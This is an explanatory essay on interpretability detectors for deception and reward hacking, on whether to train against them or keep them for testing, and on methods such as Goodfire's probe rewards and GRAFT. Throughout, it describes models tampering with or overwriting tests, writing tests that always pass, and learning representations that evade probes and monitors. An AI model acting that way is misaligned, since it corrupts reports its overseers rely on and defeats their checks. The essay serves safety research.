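Another approach is to prove something about a model's outputs directly from its weights. The most obvious way is to run the model on every possible input. A model that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, which a computer can easily check. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to check.

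*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of how a model works to shorten proofs about its performance. The paper studies small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. If we can show from the weights that attention always concentrates on the largest number, and separately that the rest of the network copies whatever attention selects, we don't have to go through every combination of numbers.

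"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy, using models from 151 training runs that were trained to pick the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. However, these models are tiny, and "harmful text" has no exact definition as "the largest number" does.

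The main obstacle was the unexplained part of the weights. It consists of small terms that look like noise and mostly cancel out in practice. But a short proof can't check every combination of these terms, so it has to use the worst case for each one, and those worst cases add up from one part of the network to the next.

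## Should internal signals be used in training or kept for testing?

A developer with a detector for deception in a model's activations could use it to penalize deception during training, or save it to test the finished model. It's hard to use the same detector for both, because a model trained until it passes a test will pass whether or not training fixed the problem.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the best-documented success so far, Goodfire used probes to reward a model for correcting its false claims. But the reward probes never read the activations of the model being trained, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement.

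### The case for holding a detector back

Suppose a training process makes one model in ten deceptive, and a detector flags 90 percent of deceptive models and 5 percent of honest ones. If the detector was not used in training, then out of 1,000 models it passes 10 of the 100 deceptive ones and 855 of the 900 honest ones, so about 1.2 percent of the models that pass are deceptive.

Now suppose the developer trains every model until it passes the detector. This makes half of the deceptive models honest, while the other half come to represent deception in a way the detector can't recognize. Only 5 percent of all models are now deceptive, but every model passes, so the detector no longer helps find them. The developer needs another detector, and its value depends on whether it misses the same models.

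| How the developer uses detectors | Deceptive models among those that pass |
|---|---|
| No detector | 10% |
| One, for testing only | 1.2% |
| One, for training only | 5% |
| One for training, another with unrelated errors for testing | 0.6% |
| One for training, another that catches only a fifth of the hidden cases | 4.2% |

These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the ranking. If training made 95 of the 100 deceptive models honest, using the detector only for training would leave 0.5 percent deceptive, which is better than using it only for testing. So the disagreement is largely about how often training removes a behavior rather than hides it, and how independent the remaining detectors are.

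Developers already train on outputs. If this stops a model's answers from revealing a behavior, they can still look for it in the model's written reasoning, and then in its activations. If training also hides the behavior from tools that read activations, developers have no earlier stage of the computation left to examine.

### Replies to the argument

Goodfire's plan to guide training with interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, drew criticism in early 2026. Some interpretability researchers defended such work, arguing that developers always train on imperfect measures of what they want and that nobody has shown activations to be a worse target than answers. Critics replied that training on activations leaves developers with fewer independent ways to check the model afterwards.

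Defenders of training on internal signals also argue that interpretability tools may not all fail at once. A model that evades a linear probe might still be detected by a nonlinear probe or an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also doubted that current tools were reliable enough to be worth reserving for testing. That doubt is weaker now that Anthropic has used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders in a pre-deployment audit.

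Another disagreement is about how often to retrain a probe. If the probe stays frozen and training moves a property to another direction, the developer can probably find it again by training a new probe on the finished model. Retraining every 100 steps would follow the property as it moves, but a run of 10,000 steps would then train the model against 100 successive probes, which could favor representations that no probe of this kind can read. But if the property has repeatedly moved in ways a linear probe could follow, it may continue to do so, and a new probe trained on the finished model would still work.

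The two sides also disagree about the practical risk. Some defenders expect leading companies to avoid these methods for now because they complicate already delicate training systems. One skeptic of that view estimated that adding them would take a few days. Reward models are already similar to probes, since they typically apply a linear layer to a network's final vector.

Critics worry most that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone shows that it damages monitoring. Defenders answer that finding out whether it does requires experiments that train on internal signals. That is a good reason to run such experiments on small models, but a weaker reason to use the techniques in a model that developers intend to release.

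### Goodfire's feature rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims and to correct the ones it makes. Checking every claim with a web search during reinforcement learning would be very expensive, so they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a set of claims and corrections this way. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

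The method has four steps:

1. A probe finds the parts of a response that make factual claims.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If that probability is high, Gemma reconsiders the claim in a separate context. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. A reward probe scores the response. One probe scores retractions and another scores corrections.

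Training then makes highly scored responses more likely. The original Gemma rates whether the text of each response is readable and relevant, and the reward is the probe's score multiplied by these ratings. A Lagrange multiplier, adjusted during training, steers the model toward a 60:40 ratio of corrections to retractions.

The model trained for 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

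With the full procedure at test time, the rate of false claims fell by 58 percent. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 possible responses. The procedure used a majority vote to decide whether to correct or retract the claim, used the reward probes to pick the best response, and inserted that response into the text before the model continued.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
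|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Inserted responses lead to fewer false claims later in the text | 35 |
| The responses correct or retract false claims | 13 |

Without the inserted responses, the reduction was 31 percent. An untrained Gemma achieved about the same reduction when it used the monitoring probes and had its own responses inserted. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from the test-time procedure. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post about the paper, attributes a 24.9 percent reduction in later false claims to inserted responses from the untrained model.

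The procedure also missed many errors. The probes detected 56 percent of the trained model's false claims. Of these, the model corrected 22 percent and properly retracted another 36 percent, resolving about a third of all its false claims.

Training hardly changed Gemma's scores on most standard tests, although its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent. Gemma made about as many claims per response after training (63.4 on average) as before (63.6), so it didn't become more accurate just by saying less.

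The evaluation also isn't fully independent of the training, because Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the results. If Gemini tends to accept plausible but false corrections, the probes could learn that error, the model could learn to exploit it during training, and the final grades wouldn't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

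### Why the frozen copy matters

The reward probes still worked after training, choosing good responses about equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's, though this check used only one training run. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behavior was far easier than changing its representations, but calls the result "only a first data point".

However, training never rewarded a change in the representations themselves. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. Let p(y) be the probability that the trained model writes text y, and R(y) the reward for that text. The average reward is Σ p(y)·R(y), and a small change in the weights changes it by approximately

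Σ Δp(y)·R(y) + Σ p(y)·ΔR(y)

The first sum is the effect of writing different text, and the second is the effect of changing the reward for the same text. With a frozen reader, the second sum is zero because the trained model's weights don't affect how the copy processes a given text. Two models that write the same texts with the same probabilities therefore earn the same average reward, however different their activations are.

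Goodfire's method is therefore an output constraint, even though it uses an internal instrument to score the output.

If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, training could change the probe's reading by changing which text the model produces or how it represents the same text. Differentiating through the probe gives gradient descent a direct way to change the representation. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the reading only as a score, so its updates are based only on which text should become more or less likely. These updates could still favor text, including written reasoning, that happens to produce acceptable activations. Some researchers expect this approach to make the probe less unreliable than differentiating through it would, but others think it could teach forms of evasion that work against more probes.

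Training on text for 360 steps didn't noticeably disturb the features that Goodfire's probes read. This is useful evidence about side effects, but it doesn't show that the features would survive a direct penalty. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that, with further optimization, evading even the frozen probes might become easier than learning the task.

Freezing the reader doesn't prevent reward hacking either. The model could learn to write false corrections that look right to the original Gemma, just as it could exploit any other flawed judge. The frozen copy also sees only text, so it can't directly read an intention that the trained model represents but doesn't express. This limitation matters more for deception than for factual errors, which are in the text.

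### Current practice

The leading companies now have more reason to want detectors that read activations. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly toward a complete account of how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift toward monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words and toward finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

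One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

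If written reasoning becomes less useful, developers will depend more on activations for evidence. Training that makes activations harder to read would then be more harmful. But developers would also have more reason to train on internal signals, because these may reveal problems that the text doesn't.

Goodfire's recent work includes monitoring as well as training. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs across three leading open models and three common tests of AI agents. These figures cover tampering with tests, but can also include reasoning about hidden tests or copying a remembered solution when the instructions ask for an original one.

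The researchers compared models' average activations on simple synthetic code examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. Ordinary internet text about gaming a metric, such as a passage about computers designed to run fast only during speed tests, also activates it strongly. This suggests that the direction represents something broader than a coding pattern. Probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed.

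Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training runs and find faulty environments, which developers can repair before training continues. Repairing an environment removes the opportunity to cheat without rewarding the model for satisfying the probe. But if developers repair only the environments the probe flags, the remaining faults will tend to be ones it misses.

OpenAI also uses activation probes for monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the first layer of a system that also includes a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders. OpenAI considers it a separate problem to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide their behavior.

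On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as outside organizations that will assess its models from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will independently evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Goodfire, which is known for using internal signals in training, will now have a role in testing.

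In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

Goodfire also has a potential conflict of interest. OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Even when a detector is independent of training, the people who run it may depend financially on the developer.

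### Training on some signals and reserving others

Goodfire has suggested dividing interpretability tools between training and testing. Training needs tools that use little enough compute to run at every step, such as sparse autoencoders. A final test happens much less often, so it can use tools that need a lot of compute, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length.

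This division preserves evidence only if the tools fail in different ways. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent features. If training pushes a property into a form that breaks those assumptions, an autoencoder and a linear probe may both miss it, as in the last row of the earlier table. Goodfire has more hope for activation oracles as tests because they can read more complicated patterns. Developers would still need to check that an oracle can find features that training has hidden from autoencoders and probes.

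Another option is to use a monitor to select which examples the model learns from. *Steering RL Training* compares two ways of doing this in a programming environment where Qwen3-4B can solve a problem or overwrite the function that tests its answer. Without intervention, the model learned to cheat within about 100 steps in every run. One method penalizes the answers the monitor flags, and the other excludes them from the weight updates.

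Screening avoids an explicit penalty but can still reward evasion. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a hard problem. Five fail without cheating, four cheat in a way the monitor detects, and one cheats in a way the monitor misses. After screening, six attempts remain, and the undetected cheat is the only one with a high reward. Training therefore makes that kind of cheating more likely.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different use of a monitor. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to each layer and freezes the original weights. Answers the monitor flags keep their full reward but update only one of the sets, which the developer deletes after training. Other answers update both. The model also trains on a separate task with only the permanent set switched on, so that this set learns to work without the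 other.

The monitor never lowers a reward, so a model that already succeeds with a detectable cheat gains nothing by switching to an undetectable one. The monitors in these experiments read text, but a probe could fill the same role.

One experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to use each given number once. The model returned a solution and a function to test it, so it could cheat by writing a test that always passed, removing the check on how often it used each number, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only tests that always passed.

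With a reward penalty, the model stopped supplying tests that always passed, but it removed the check on the numbers in about 26 percent of its answers. With GRAFT, the full model, including the temporary neurons, supplied tests that always passed in up to 38 percent of its answers during training. Deleting those neurons cut cheating of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the remaining model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When Ward and colleagues trained and deleted the same neurons without using the monitor, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of its answers.

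GRAFT is weaker when undetected cheating is already common, because unflagged answers also update the permanent neurons. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

The method also leaves the monitor unreliable as a final test. In the puzzle experiment, the monitor would detect almost no cheating in either the model trained with a penalty or the one trained with GRAFT, even though one cheated in about a quarter of its answers and the other almost never did. Ward and colleagues could tell the models apart because they had kept a correct test function out of training.

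Even a detector kept for testing can lose some independence when developers act on its findings. If a model fails and they train another one the same way from a new random start, the 1.2 percent figure from the earlier example still applies. If they keep changing the training method until a model passes, they are optimizing against the detector, although much more slowly than gradient descent would. Using interpretability to find and fix the causes of misbehavior also makes the detector less independent, so developers need to check the fix with a detector that didn't guide it.
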